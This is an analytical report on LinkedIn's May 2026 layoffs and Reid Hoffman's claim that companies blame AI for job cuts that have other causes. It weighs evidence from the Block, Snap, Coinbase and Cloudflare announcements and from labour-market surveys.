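# LinkedIn's May 2026 layoffs and Reid Hoffman's warning about blaming AI

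## What LinkedIn announced and what Hoffman said

On 13 May 2026 LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional social network, told staff it was cutting jobs. An anonymous source put the cut at about 5% of a workforce of more than 17,500, according to Reuters' *LinkedIn planning to lay off 5% of staff in latest tech-sector cuts* (2026). About a week earlier, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had warned that companies would announce more layoffs "because" of artificial intelligence (AI) when there might also be other causes. News reports soon linked the two events, and LinkedIn's cuts became part of a wider argument about how many of 2026's layoffs AI really caused.

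LinkedIn sells recruiting tools and subscriptions. Microsoft bought it about ten years ago for $26.2 billion, and in January 2026 LinkedIn reported quarterly revenue above $5 billion for the first time, according to the technology news site GeekWire. When the cuts came, revenue in the latest quarter was 12% higher than a year before. *LinkedIn, Cisco announce 252 more Bay area job cuts* (Mullick, 2026) put LinkedIn's revenue at $19.8 billion for Microsoft's 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June, and its membership at more than 1.3 billion.

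Daniel Shapero, who announced the cuts, had been chief executive for only a few weeks, after serving as chief operating officer since 2021. The Next Web (2026) reported that he took over in late April from Ryan Roslansky, who moved up to a Microsoft post overseeing LinkedIn and Office. Microsoft, LinkedIn's parent company, had already cut 6,000 jobs in the spring of 2025 and another 9,000 that July. Shortly before LinkedIn's announcement, Microsoft offered voluntary retirement for the first time, to thousands of staff. GeekWire noted that Microsoft has repeatedly denied a direct link between its cuts and its use of AI to automate coding.

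Hoffman is an investor who co-founded two AI companies, Inflection AI and Manas AI. He sits on Microsoft's board but does not run LinkedIn.

### The post and the memo

Hoffman had been making a broader version of his argument since at least April. In an interview that aired on 13 April at a conference in Washington, he predicted that people would blame AI for "just about everything". Semafor's *Reid Hoffman says AI is going to be blamed* (2026) reports that his example was electricity prices, which he said had risen without any correlation with data centres.

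By 7 May, The Times of India's *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman has a 'reminder' for everyone on AI layoffs* (2026) had quoted in full Hoffman's post about layoffs on the social network X. Hoffman wrote that "we're likely to see more layoffs announced 'because' of AI", explaining that "it makes companies seem strong and moving forward". He added that it was important "not to ignore other factors, including hiring trends 2020-2023". The last phrase refers to large-scale overhiring by technology companies, which took on more staff in those years than they needed in the long term.

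Hoffman wrote only that other factors "might be present" in layoffs. He did not deny that AI plays a part, and he named no company.

Hoffman's post came at least six days before LinkedIn announced its layoffs, and it was not about LinkedIn. Other companies' layoffs were in the news that week. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had just said it would cut 700 employees, or 14% of its staff, citing both the crypto market and a plan to reorganise around "AI-native pods". Snap had eliminated 1,000 jobs in April, and Meta was about to lay off some 8,000 people. Hoffman sits on Microsoft's board, so he may have known that cuts were coming at LinkedIn, but nothing in his wording points to them.

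Shapero sent his memo at 7 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 13 May. Anyone losing a job would get a calendar invitation within the hour, according to *LinkedIn to lay off staff and scale back investments*, index.vn's repost of a story by Business Insider, which had seen the memo. Staff in Asia and the Pacific had to wait until Thursday to find out, TechRepublic reported in *LinkedIn Cuts Jobs Despite Revenue Growth as Tech Layoffs Keep Spreading*. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft's LinkedIn Is Cutting Jobs in Latest Industry Cull* (2026) has a timestamp equivalent to 7:37 a.m. Pacific, 37 minutes after the memo.

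Bloomberg paraphrased Shapero as telling staff that LinkedIn had to operate more profitably. He wrote that the company needed to "reinvent how we work, with agile teams focused on our highest priorities", according to Business Chief's *LinkedIn's CEO Announces Layoffs Despite Growth in Revenue*. He also said it would shift investment towards areas such as infrastructure and spend less on marketing campaigns, outside vendors, customer events and underused office space. A spokesperson gave the press a blander account, saying the company had made "organizational changes to best position ourselves for future success" as part of its regular planning.

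AI was missing from both explanations. Shapero did not discuss it in the memo, according to Business Chief, although LinkedIn's marketing chief mentioned AI tools when she wrote to staff the next day. The local news site DanvilleSanRamon (2026) asked LinkedIn whether AI had played a role, and the spokesperson Jonny Wing declined to comment on the record.

On 14 May, headlines began to pair Hoffman's warning with LinkedIn's layoffs. The connection was easy to make because Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn and job cuts were mounting across the industry. Layoffs.fyi, a website that counts technology layoffs, had recorded more than 92,000 for the year when The Times of India wrote about Hoffman's post and more than 103,000 when Reuters wrote about LinkedIn, compared with about 124,000 in all of 2025. But Hoffman was not responding to LinkedIn's cuts, and LinkedIn had not blamed AI for them, though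 a reader who saw only the headlines could easily think otherwise.

### How many jobs, and where

The 5% figure is less certain than its wide use suggests. It comes from one of the two people who spoke to Reuters anonymously. Business Chief reported that a LinkedIn spokesperson disputed the figure but would not give another or say whether the true one was higher or lower. Business Chief also attributes the 5% to Shapero's memo, probably by mistake. Business Insider's reporters had seen the memo and still described the number of people affected as unclear, and GeekWire reported that the company had not disclosed it.

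Most of the other totals derive from that 5%. The most common is 875, which is 5% of 17,500. Engadget's *LinkedIn is reportedly laying off five percent of its workforce* and TechRepublic both show the calculation. The Next Web started from the same percentage and headcount but arrived at 900 to 1,000, which would require a workforce of 18,000 to 20,000. In December, Mullick gave "approximately 875 positions" as the size of the global cut without mentioning the source or the dispute.

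Five notices from LinkedIn in the California Employment Development Department's *WARN report for 7 1 25 to 6 30 26* (2026) add up to 606 permanent job cuts. All five are dated 15 May and take effect on 13 July. This total covers only California, but it does not depend on anonymous sources. US federal law and some state laws require employers to give advance notice of a large layoff, in a filing called a WARN notice after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act. In California, employers with at least 75 staff generally must give at least 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more, according to *灣區科技裁員潮未止 思科LinkedIn再裁252人* (2026), a Chinese-language news report by 星島日報.

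| Place | Notices of 15 May 2026 | Notices reported on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain View | 352 | 41 |
| San Francisco | 108 | 10 |
| Staff working from home | 66 | none |
| Sunnyvale | 59 | 19 |
| Carpinteria | 21 | none |
| Total | 606 | 70 |

The 606 cuts in California alone come to about 3.5% of 17,500 employees, so the worldwide share was very likely at least that large, and 5% is believable. If the total was 875, nearly 70% of the cuts fell in California and only about 270 in the rest of the world. The notices are consistent with that total, but also with a higher one.

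The cuts affected engineering, product, marketing and the Global Business Organization, LinkedIn's sales arm. LinkedIn also closed its office in Graz, Austria, according to Engadget and to IBTimes UK's *Read LinkedIn CEO's Internal Memo Announcing Layoffs*. Nobody has published a worldwide breakdown by occupation, but DanvilleSanRamon found that about two-thirds of the 606 people in the California filings, or roughly 400, were staff or managers in software development. Many Silicon Valley developers now have AI write code for them, as Reuters noted in its report on the layoffs, so the concentration of cuts in software gives some reason to take AI seriously as a cause. It falls well short of proof, because a software company that cuts staff for any reason will probably lose a lot of programmers.

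On 1 December the San Francisco Chronicle reported that LinkedIn had filed notices for another 70 permanent layoffs at three Bay Area offices. Many headlines gave the number as 252, which included 182 jobs that the networking company Cisco was cutting nearby. 星島日報 reported that LinkedIn gave no reason in the notices and did not disclose which departments would lose people. It is therefore unclear whether these layoffs are part of the reorganisation that Shapero began in May.

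Their timing is also odd. Mullick, citing the state notices, reports that they take effect on 12 July 2027, more than seven months after the news broke. LinkedIn gave about two months' warning in May. *Cisco To Cut Another 182 Jobs In California Amid Surging AI-Driven Revenue* (Narcisi, 2026) reports that the cuts in Cisco's latest notices, filed in November, take effect on 19 January 2027. A typing error by one journalist looks unlikely, because 星島日報 also gives July 2027 and relied on a different newspaper, the New York Post. An error in the filing itself would explain both accounts. However, 12 July 2027 is exactly 52 weeks after the May layoffs took effect, so someone at LinkedIn may have chosen it deliberately, though it could be a coincidence. The date is unconfirmed.

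### What "because of AI" can mean

One of Reuters' sources said the aim of the May layoffs was not for AI to replace jobs at LinkedIn. Engadget reported more loosely that LinkedIn was not explicitly citing AI as a reason. Business Chief reported that company representatives had called the decision unrelated to AI replacing roles and had described the goal as higher profit and more investment in infrastructure. None of these statements rules out a role for AI, because AI can lead to a layoff by at least four routes, and replacing a worker is only one of them. The examples below are invented.

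- Replacement means cutting a job because AI now does its tasks. An insurer installs a system that settles routine claims and dismisses the forty clerks who used to settle them.
- Reorganisation around AI means cutting jobs because managers expect smaller teams with AI tools to do the same work. A software firm gives its programmers coding assistants and shrinks each team from eight people to five.
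- An anticipatory layoff is one that managers make because they expect AI to do the work later, though it does not yet. A bank lets its translators go in the spring because it has ordered a translation system for the following year.
- A funding layoff cuts payroll to pay for AI infrastructure, or to protect profit while the company pays for it. A retailer disbands its events team and puts the salaries towards a data centre.

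Large technology companies now put most of their capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, into data centres and chips.

A company engages in AI washing when it names AI as the reason for a layoff that has mainly other causes. The term describes what the company announces, unlike the four routes, which describe what caused the cut. For example, a games studio would be AI washing if it dismissed a third of its staff after losing half its sales, then told investors that AI had made it leaner.

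Imagining that every AI tool stopped working tomorrow helps to separate these cases. The insurer would have to rehire clerks within days, and the software firm's five-person teams would start to miss deadlines. The bank's daily work would go on as before, since the translation system has not arrived, but the bank would discover that it had dismissed its translators for nothing. The retailer never used AI to organise events, and cut those jobs because of the cost of the data centre. The games studio would have cut the same jobs without AI.

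The retailer also shows how "because of AI" can be true in one sense and false in another. AI did not take over the events team's work, so a spokesperson could honestly deny that it had, and a journalist could accurately report the denial. But the team would still have jobs if the company had not decided to invest in AI, so a dismissed employee who blames AI can also be right.

Layoffs usually have several causes. Suppose a company dismisses 100 people, 70 because sales have fallen and 30 because a chatbot has taken over their work. If the company blamed AI for all 100 dismissals, it would be AI washing, even though some of the replacement was real. Coinbase's announcement cited both a weak crypto market and a reorganisation around AI. Outsiders can seldom tell how many jobs were lost to each cause. Managers may not know either, if they set a savings target first and picked the jobs afterwards.

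Hoffman warned about companies that announce layoffs "because" of AI. LinkedIn did not give AI as a reason when it announced its May layoffs, so by this definition they were not AI washing, whatever their actual cause. The denial that Reuters obtained covers only replacement and rests on one anonymous source. It does not rule out the other three routes or causes unrelated to AI.

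## Hoffman's case that AI is a convenient explanation

Hoffman's post on X was two sentences long. He had given the reasoning behind it three months earlier, on 11 February 2026, in *Making sense of the layoff wave* (2026), an episode of Possible, the podcast he hosts with Aria Finger. Finger said US companies had announced 108,000 job cuts in January, the worst January since the Great Recession. She asked him whether AI was behind the layoffs or whether companies were just branding them as AI layoffs.

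His answer was mostly about how a layoff looks to investors:

- Investors usually take a layoff as a sign that a company is in trouble, so managers avoid cutting jobs on their own unless they have to.
- Sometimes many companies cut at once, typically after a fall in the market. In such a "layoff season", managers under no financial pressure can cut jobs too, because their company no longer stands out.
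- Naming AI works even better than hiding in the crowd. A manager who puts a layoff down to AI presents the company as quick to adopt new technology, and the cut becomes "a signal of strength, not weakness".
- Journalists and the government gain from the same story. Journalists get a drama of human workers against machines, and the government gets a culprit other than its own tariffs.

Hoffman concluded that "almost none of the numbers have anything to do with AI yet". He attributed the layoffs to odd hiring decisions from the Covid years, which companies were still "refactoring", and to tariffs that changed too often for businesses to plan around.

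Managers may well have a reason to blame AI whatever the true cause of a layoff, including when software really did replace the workers. If companies would blame AI in both cases, an outsider can't learn the cause from hearing them do it. Hoffman needs evidence about the causes themselves to support his conclusion of "almost none".

### How well the signalling story holds up

The idea of layoff seasons is plausible but hard to test. By Finger's figures, three companies (Amazon, UPS and Dow) accounted for almost half of January's cuts, which looks more like a few very large layoffs than many companies using one another as cover. Smaller companies could still have been following the largest ones. Even a clear cluster of layoffs would be weak evidence that companies were using one another as cover, because companies also cut jobs at the same time when something affects them all, such as a recession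 or a sudden improvement in AI.

Hoffman's theory predicts that some healthy companies will cut jobs when layoffs are common. LinkedIn, with revenue up 12%, fits that prediction, but so would a healthy company that had found it could do the same work with fewer people.

The claim that AI makes a layoff look strong depends on how managers expect investors to react. That expectation may be wrong, though managers can still act on it. The Irish Times (2026) reports a Financial Times analysis in which fewer than half of job-cut announcements lifted the share price the next day. Helen Poitevin, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Gartner, thinks many chief executives use layoffs to show quick returns from AI. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, and several other observers told the Washington Post that AI could serve as a shareholder-friendly excuse,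 in a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried. Poitevin and Mukunda are both inferring a motive from outside, and neither offers a memo or an admission from a company that did this.

Hoffman left out the risks of blaming layoffs on AI. Staff who hear that software has replaced their colleagues may start looking for other jobs, and customers and politicians may be angry. LinkedIn was growing, and its parent company is one of the world's largest sellers of AI, so by his reasoning it had a strong incentive to present its May layoffs as a success of AI adoption. But Shapero's memo did not mention AI. One exception does not refute the tendency Hoffman described, but LinkedIn's managers apparently saw little to gain from attributing the layoffs to AI.

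His remarks about the press and the government are weaker. Reporters like stories about machines competing with workers, but they also like stories about executives lying, and "AI washing" has made plenty of headlines. Hoffman said the government would "obviously want this" but gave no example of an official blaming AI for layoffs that tariffs had caused.

Tariffs are a reasonable explanation for some companies. Hoffman said he knew chief executives who would sell their US business if they could, to escape the "roller coaster". But this uncertainty probably explains weak hiring better than layoffs. A manager who cannot predict next year's tariffs has reason to put off decisions that are expensive to reverse, including hiring new staff and dismissing trained ones. Tariffs are also a much more plausible explanation for UPS, which moves parcels across borders, and Dow, which sells chemicals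 abroad, than for LinkedIn.

The evidence that AI was not the cause is the least satisfying part of the episode. Hoffman had asked people with a view across whole industries whether they saw AI replacing jobs, and said that everyone had answered no except those he thought wanted media attention. Nobody else can check those conversations, and the exception allows him to discount anyone who answered yes. He also knew of contrary research, because in September 2025 he had written a thread about a Stanford study of young workers. The study linked AI to falling employment in occupations with high AI exposure, meaning those in which current AI can do or speed up many of the tasks.

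Some economists also put the effect above zero. Goldman Sachs estimated in April 2026 that AI was removing about 16,000 net US jobs a month, and in June it lowered the estimate to about 11,000, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX ‘isn’t an AI company’*. Those numbers are small in a country with roughly 160 million jobs, so "almost none" might still be a fair description, but "no evidence as yet" would not be.

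### What he has conceded, and when

Hoffman does expect AI to affect jobs. In June 2025 Safian, in *Navigating Chaos*, asked him about a warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that a "white-collar bloodbath" was coming. Hoffman had phoned Amodei to dispute the word "bloodbath". He agreed that AI would transform a huge number of jobs over "a decade or three" and eliminate some, but thought people would work alongside AI for many years first. He compared AI to the spreadsheet, which replaced handwritten ledgers and left accountants with broader and more interesting work.

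Despite his reputation as a sceptic, he also said in that interview that "people are underestimating AI's impact on jobs". He complained that talk of a bloodbath caused panic and won headlines without helping anyone plan a career. Part of his case is weaker now, though. To show that companies could not do without their accountants, marketers or salespeople, he asked whether GPT-4 could replace them. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in 2023, and it was already an old model when he chose it.

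By February 2026 Hoffman was making a much more definite claim about the present, with several concessions. Small businesses had told him about tasks that used to take three people and now took one. Usually, he said, the other two had moved to work that the business had never had time for. He gave the example of his own podcast, whose producers use AI to release short episodes in many languages. Human translators would have cost too much, so no translator lost a job.

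This is a good reason to expect fewer layoffs than a count of automated tasks would suggest, but a weaker reason to think that employment is unaffected. If the business would eventually have hired two people for that neglected work, AI has prevented two hires, which layoff figures don't include.

Hoffman expected the first substantial losses in customer service, where companies already make people follow scripts. He thought the largest employers of customer service staff would automate first, because automation takes effort and they have the most to save. Such a company might try to replace 70% of its current customer service costs and keep only its best people for the problems AI could not handle. He knew from talking to firms that sell these systems that dozens of companies had run trials.

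Much of that work is done in the Philippines and India, so he thought the first job losses might happen there and not appear in US figures in 2026. He allowed that they might have begun in 2025. His "almost none of the numbers" could therefore be true of American layoff announcements even if AI was already putting people out of work in the Philippines.

In April, Hoffman told Semafor's conference that recent graduates were struggling because of "global turbulence", including tariffs and military conflicts, and that people wrongly blamed AI. At the Consensus conference in Miami, according to CEOInterviews' *Reid Hoffman on AI impact on workforce*, he said that companies announcing AI layoffs were correcting for pandemic overhiring and had not become more productive, "maybe other than Meta". The exception is curious because Meta's chief executive had tied its cuts to capital spending and denied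 that AI tools were replacing the workers.

On 21 May, eight days after LinkedIn announced its cuts, Hoffman published an essay, "Moral Promise Between Companies and Employees". He argues that some scepticism about AI layoffs is warranted, but that dismissing AI's impact is more dangerous than overreacting to it. Readers who know only his post on X might not expect this view.

Hoffman discussed graduates again on 17 June in the Masters of Scale interview *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*. He said the shortage of entry-level jobs was "not really because of AI", but added that "there may be some of that". He blamed global turbulence, overhiring and the discovery that remote work is hard to do well. When the interviewer, Rana el Kaliouby, suggested there was a lot of AI washing, he agreed.

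Hoffman has named different causes on different occasions. He cited overhiring in February, May and June, but tariffs only in February and April, wars only in April, and remote work only in June. These causes could all be operating at once, and he was sometimes explaining a shortage of entry-level jobs and sometimes a wave of layoffs. Still, he has never said how much each cause contributes, and his explanation is very hard to disprove if he can keep adding causes to it.

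His view of AI's own share has shifted slightly, from no evidence in February to perhaps some in June. He had allowed for this in February, when he said "yet" several times and expected that 2026 might bring "substantive job transitions". His phrase "almost none of the numbers" was a judgement about January's layoffs, not later ones.

### "Doing more, not spending less"

Hoffman's scepticism comes from his view that companies make money from AI "by doing more, not spending less". At Consensus he gave the example of a company with ten engineers that finds it can manage with three. He did not think the saving would give it a lasting advantage. He thinks lasting gains come from using AI to develop better products, reach more customers and respond to them faster.

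He did not explain why, but any competitor can buy the same coding tools and dismiss seven of its own engineers. Once they all have, customers will push prices down and get most of the saving. A company that keeps its ten engineers and builds something its competitors lack may have an advantage for years.

Even if this is right, companies will not necessarily keep their staff. If three engineers can do the work of ten, a company needs more than three times as much worthwhile engineering to keep all ten busy. A start-up with a long list of unbuilt features may have that much, but a mature business whose customers are mostly content may not. Competition can also force cuts. When rivals have lowered their costs and prices, a company that still pays ten engineers to do three people's work will lose money. Hoffman's theory explains why cutting jobs is a poor way to gain an advantage, but it leaves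 open whether companies will have to cut jobs to remain competitive.

The best-known evidence for his view comes from Gartner (2026), which surveyed 350 business executives in the third quarter of 2025. Each worked for an organisation with annual revenue of at least $1 billion that was already piloting or using AI agents, "intelligent automation" or other autonomous technology. About 80% reported cutting their workforce. Companies that reported higher returns from the technology made cuts at nearly the same rate as those with modest gains or worse. Poitevin told Angelo (2026), in *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*, that the companies with the best returns were using AI to make their workers more productive, and that the layoffs looked like "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts".

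If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, companies whose AI worked well should have been cutting more than companies whose AI did not. Gartner found no such difference, and that is a point in Hoffman's favour. But the survey has several limits:

- Every company in it was already using or testing automation. Without a group that was not, there is no telling whether 80% is high. Large companies often cut jobs somewhere in the course of a year.
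- The technology covered is broader than what most people now mean by AI. Gartner's definition of autonomous business includes digital twins, which are software models of physical things, and older software that automates routine office tasks.
- Executives judged their own returns, and they answered at a single point in time. Some may have cut jobs too recently for any benefit to appear.
- With 350 respondents split into two equal groups, a gap of less than about eight percentage points would be within sampling error.
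- The answers date from the third quarter of 2025, when AI agents were a good deal less capable than they were by the time of LinkedIn's layoffs.

The finding also does not distinguish AI washing from anticipatory layoffs, because both would appear as job cuts with poor returns. Press accounts made the survey seem more conclusive than it was. Angelo's article describes the companies as cutting jobs "due to automation", but Gartner's announcement reports only that companies using the technology had cut jobs.

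Gartner advises companies to invest in people's skills and redesign their roles, which is the kind of work companies hire Gartner to help with. It also predicts that autonomous business will create more jobs than it removes by 2028 or 2029, but the survey does not test that prediction.

Hoffman also thinks that employers who see AI only as a way to save money are failing their staff. In the subtitle of his May essay, he warns that they will miss "the alliance-building moments that determine who actually thrives". The word "alliance" goes back to *The Alliance*, his 2014 book with Ben Casnocha and Chris Yeh. The book argues that a company can no longer honestly promise anyone a job for life, but it can promise to make employees more valuable, to itself or to their next employer, if they help make the company more valuable.

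Applied to AI, this means training people to use the new tools and being candid about which jobs may go. It does not rule out layoffs, and Hoffman said in February that a layoff may be a very good thing for a company to do. A company could cut 5% of its staff and still keep this kind of promise if it had left those people better placed to find other work, but the promise would be harder to keep if the company gave them a false reason for the cut.

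### Andreessen, Altman and Oxford Economics

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and a Meta board member, makes a blunter version of the argument. "Essentially, every large company is overstaffed", he said on a podcast in March (Angelo, 2026, *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce*). He said they were all overstaffed by at least 25%, most by 50% and many by 75%, and that AI had now given all of them a "silver bullet excuse".

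Andreessen cited no data for these percentages. If large companies are always overstaffed, overstaffing cannot explain why they cut jobs in 2026 and not in 2019. To explain the timing, he needs to identify something that changed, and the only change he names is that companies now have AI as an excuse.

He also argued that AI could not have caused layoffs before December 2025 because it was not yet good enough to do the jobs that companies were cutting. This counters claims that AI replaced workers in 2025, but it does not rule out layoffs made in anticipation of what AI would later do. The argument may also not apply to LinkedIn's layoffs. Andreessen implied that AI might have become good enough in December, and LinkedIn cut its staff five months later.

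Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is more careful. In February he said there was "some AI washing" and "some real displacement", but he did not know the proportions. In March, according to The Times of India, he went further and said that "almost every company that does layoffs is blaming AI".

That is wrong for 2025, at least. The consultancy Oxford Economics examined the reasons US employers gave for job cuts in the first eleven months of the year, as counted by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers attributed 55,000 cuts to AI, or 4.5% of the total, and 245,000 to market and economic conditions, according to Fortune (2026). Even if all 55,000 were cases of AI washing, the practice would account for fewer than one in twenty announced job cuts.

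Employers cited AI as a reason for layoffs much more often in 2026. By the end of April they had attributed 49,135 job cuts to it, nearly as many as in all of 2025, and it was the leading reason they gave in March and April. Hoffman's warning in May that more such announcements were coming was timely, but the increase had already begun.

Like Hoffman, economists at Oxford Economics suspect that some companies "dress up layoffs as a good news story" when they had in fact hired too many people. But their overall judgement in *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026) is milder than his. They accept anecdotal evidence that AI is already eliminating jobs in vulnerable sectors, but they doubt that companies are replacing workers on a significant scale and do not expect AI to raise unemployment greatly over the next few years.

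Using Challenger's count in this way is slightly circular, because the count records the reasons employers give, and the argument is that those reasons are unreliable. Oxford Economics can reply that if companies exaggerate AI's role, the true share for 2025 was even lower than 4.5%. That reply is only partly convincing because a company that doesn't mention AI, as in LinkedIn's case, adds nothing to the AI total, even if AI was part of the reason for its layoffs.

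### Is pandemic overhiring still a good explanation?

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic. Amazon doubled its headcount between 2019 and 2021, but most of its employees work in warehouses and delivery, so that figure is a poor guide to its office hiring. Companies began cutting back in late 2022, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, cut 12,000 jobs in 2023. Google later removed 35% of the managers who oversaw small teams, according to Wolf Street's *Despite 4 Years of Mass-Layoffs at Alphabet & Amazon, Headcount Rose*.

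The objection is that the overhiring happened long ago. *AI-Driven Layoffs Surge in 2026 as Tech Giants Cut 100,000+ Jobs*, by the pseudonymous writer bilater, argues that it is no longer a credible explanation, given that companies such as Meta and Cloudflare are making deep cuts while moving money into AI. Companies can also shrink without layoffs. Suppose a company had 10% too many people at the end of 2022, and 10% of its staff left voluntarily each year. If it didn't replace them, the surplus would be gone in about twelve months.

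Those who still believe the overhiring explanation point to headcounts. The Times of India reports that by May 2026 the Washington Post had found from company filings that Amazon, Google and Meta together employed roughly as many people as at their 2022 peak, despite repeated layoffs. The Times of India takes this as a sign that the industry has not fully reversed its pandemic hiring.

The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. If these companies cut tens of thousands of people and then hired about as many again, they presumably thought they needed a workforce of that size. Their businesses have also grown, and a company that was too large for its revenue in 2022 may be the right size now. The writer Dror Poleg found that only two of Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were below their highest headcount at the end of 2025, and both had more revenue than in the year their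 headcount peaked. Poleg warns that his comparison does not identify layoffs or the effects of AI, and that acquisitions and outsourcing can distort it.

The headcounts suggest that in much of the cutting, companies replaced one kind of employee with another, which is close to what Hoffman means by "refactoring". But the same pattern would appear if companies were dismissing recruiters and marketing staff and hiring AI researchers, so it does little to rule out AI as a reason for the cuts.

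Hoffman's two main ideas are also hard to reconcile. If managers wait for a layoff season to get rid of surplus staff, the obvious time was 2022 and 2023, when the whole industry was cutting and no company would have looked weak for doing the same. Companies that made cuts then should have had little pandemic surplus left by 2026. Some may have cut too few people, and others may have rehired too many afterwards, but any surplus from rehiring would be due to overhiring in 2024 or 2025 and have little to do with the pandemic.

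The best evidence for Hoffman's view comes from Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block. In February 2026 he cut 40% of its workforce and attributed the cut to AI, but he later conceded that overhiring accounted for some of it, according to Angelo's article on Andreessen. So at least one company was still correcting old hiring mistakes in 2026 while it talked about AI. Snap's job cuts in April followed pressure from an activist investor, Irenic Capital, which is another ordinary cause that Hoffman did not mention.

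Overhiring remains a plausible partial cause at particular companies, but it has become a weak general explanation of the 2026 layoffs, mainly because it cannot account for their timing. Hoffman's May statement is consistent with this, since he said only that hiring trends "might be present" among the causes. His claim at Consensus that overhiring was behind every supposed AI layoff he had seen, except perhaps Meta's, needs far more evidence than he gave.

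He also tends to argue as if AI either has made workers unnecessary or is an excuse for layoffs. Layoffs made to fund AI spending fit neither description. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Meta and Uber have effectively said that they are spending so much on AI that they must cut back elsewhere, including on staff or hiring.

### What Hoffman stands to gain

Hoffman has money and reputation at stake on several sides of this question. He was a Microsoft director while he was making these arguments, so he had a legal duty to LinkedIn's owner. *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Hoffman is leaving the board in December. Directors' current terms end at the annual meeting on 8 December (凤凰网, *微软董事Walmsley放弃2026年连任竞选，董事会规模将缩减至11人*, 2026). Hoffman told el Kaliouby that he wanted to spend his time on Manas AI, his drug discovery company.

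He is also a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock and an investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He helped set up OpenAI and sat on its board until early 2023. He told Fortune (2023) that he left because of potential conflicts with start-ups. If the public came to blame AI for job losses, governments might tax or restrict it, and most of these investments would lose value.

Hoffman also has a political motive to list tariffs among the main causes of layoffs. He is a prominent opponent of President Trump, and at the end of May he published an essay accusing Trump of having him investigated to keep him quiet.

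He has also faced few hostile questions. Possible is his own podcast, and the June 2025 interview came from the team behind Masters of Scale, another podcast he hosts. El Kaliouby, whose interview appeared on the Masters of Scale website, called him a mentor and a friend, and he has invested in her fund. None of these interviewers asked him for figures.

Hoffman's investments are not a good reason to dismiss his argument, partly because they do not clearly favour one answer. Companies that sell AI to employers benefit when employers believe that it saves labour. Amodei, whose company Hoffman has backed, predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, though he has since softened this prediction. The two men reached nearly opposite conclusions despite having a stake in the same company. Hoffman has also said things that do not help his investments, such as that customer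 service is the first place where people will lose their jobs to AI.

Hoffman's interests should matter most for claims that listeners have to take on trust, above all his report that everyone he asked had seen no evidence of AI replacing jobs. They should matter much less for facts that others can look up. Amazon's headcount is in its annual reports, and Dorsey's admission about Block would be just as damaging if Hoffman had never invested in an AI company.

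## The case that AI is already replacing work

On 11 February 2026, Hoffman said that "almost none" of the recent layoffs had anything to do with AI. Fifteen days later, Jack Dorsey announced that AI had led him to cut nearly half of Block's staff. By 7 May, the heads of Snap, Coinbase and Cloudflare had also announced layoffs and mentioned AI in explaining them.

They argued that a small team with AI tools can now do what used to take a large one, so a company staffed for the old way of working has too many people. None of them claimed that software had taken over thousands of whole jobs. The layoffs they described were mostly reorganisation around AI. Coinbase's were also partly anticipatory, since its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote that the company was adjusting early.

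### Four announcements

Each company's leaders gave their reasons in writing. Dorsey gave his in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, and Evan Spiegel, who runs Snapchat's parent company, wrote to his staff in *Organizational Changes at Snap* (Spiegel, 2026). Markets Media's *Coinbase Reduces Staff by 14%* (2026) includes the full text of Armstrong's email. The founders of Cloudflare, whose network speeds up websites and protects them from attack, explained their decision in *Building for the future* (Prince and Zatlyn).

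| Company | Date in 2026 | Jobs cut | Other cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 26 February | over 4,000, from a staff of over 10,000 | overhiring during Covid, which Dorsey conceded after the announcement |
| Snap | 15 April | about 1,000, including 16% of full-time staff | the need to make a profit |
| Coinbase | 5 May | about 14% of staff, or nearly 700 | a weak crypto market |
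| Cloudflare | 7 May | over 1,100 | none |

Cloudflare's founders, Prince and Zatlyn, attributed their layoffs to AI most directly. They wrote that the layoffs were "not a cost-cutting exercise" and that the company was rethinking every team and role for a time when AI agents do much of the work. As evidence, they said the company's use of AI had risen by more than 600% in three months, with staff in engineering, finance, marketing and human resources running thousands of agent sessions a day.

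The sevenfold increase in use measures how much people used the tools, not how much more they got done. The letter has no example of a team that now does the same work with fewer people. The denial about costs is easier to believe for 2026 than for later years, because departing staff get the equivalent of full pay until the end of December and the company starts keeping the savings in January. Cloudflare (2026) expected charges of $140 million to $150 million, or roughly $130,000 for each job.

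Armstrong first cited the market, writing that Coinbase was in a "down market" and had to adjust its costs. He gave AI as the second cause, describing engineers who "use AI to ship in days what used to take a team weeks" and staff without technical training who were putting code into production. His remark that "many of our workflows are being automated" came closer to describing replacement than anything in the other three announcements.

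Armstrong also restructured Coinbase. He allowed at most five layers of management below the top, gave some managers 15 or more direct reports, and required all managers to do individual work as well as manage. The company would experiment with "one person teams", in which one employee is engineer, designer and product manager. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Coinbase didn’t just lay off 14% of its staff due to AI*, treated the flatter management structure as the main story.

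Dan Dolev, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, thought the crypto slump was "probably the real reason for most of the cuts" and AI an "easy excuse", according to cryptoevents.global. Coinbase's earlier layoffs support his view. The company cut 18% of its staff in 2022 and another 21% in January 2023, both times during a slump and before AI could do much of an engineer's work. The 2026 cut was smaller than either, so a bad market could explain all of it. The market does not explain the one-person teams as well, though Armstrong himself pointed out that having fewer managers also saves money.

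Spiegel's reasons were largely financial. He expected to cut Snap's annual costs by more than $500 million by the second half of 2026 and bring the company closer to a profit. In his memo, he presented AI as making the smaller workforce workable by letting teams "reduce repetitive work" and move faster. He named three projects where small squads using AI tools had made progress, including Snapchat+ (the paid version of the app) and the advertising platform.

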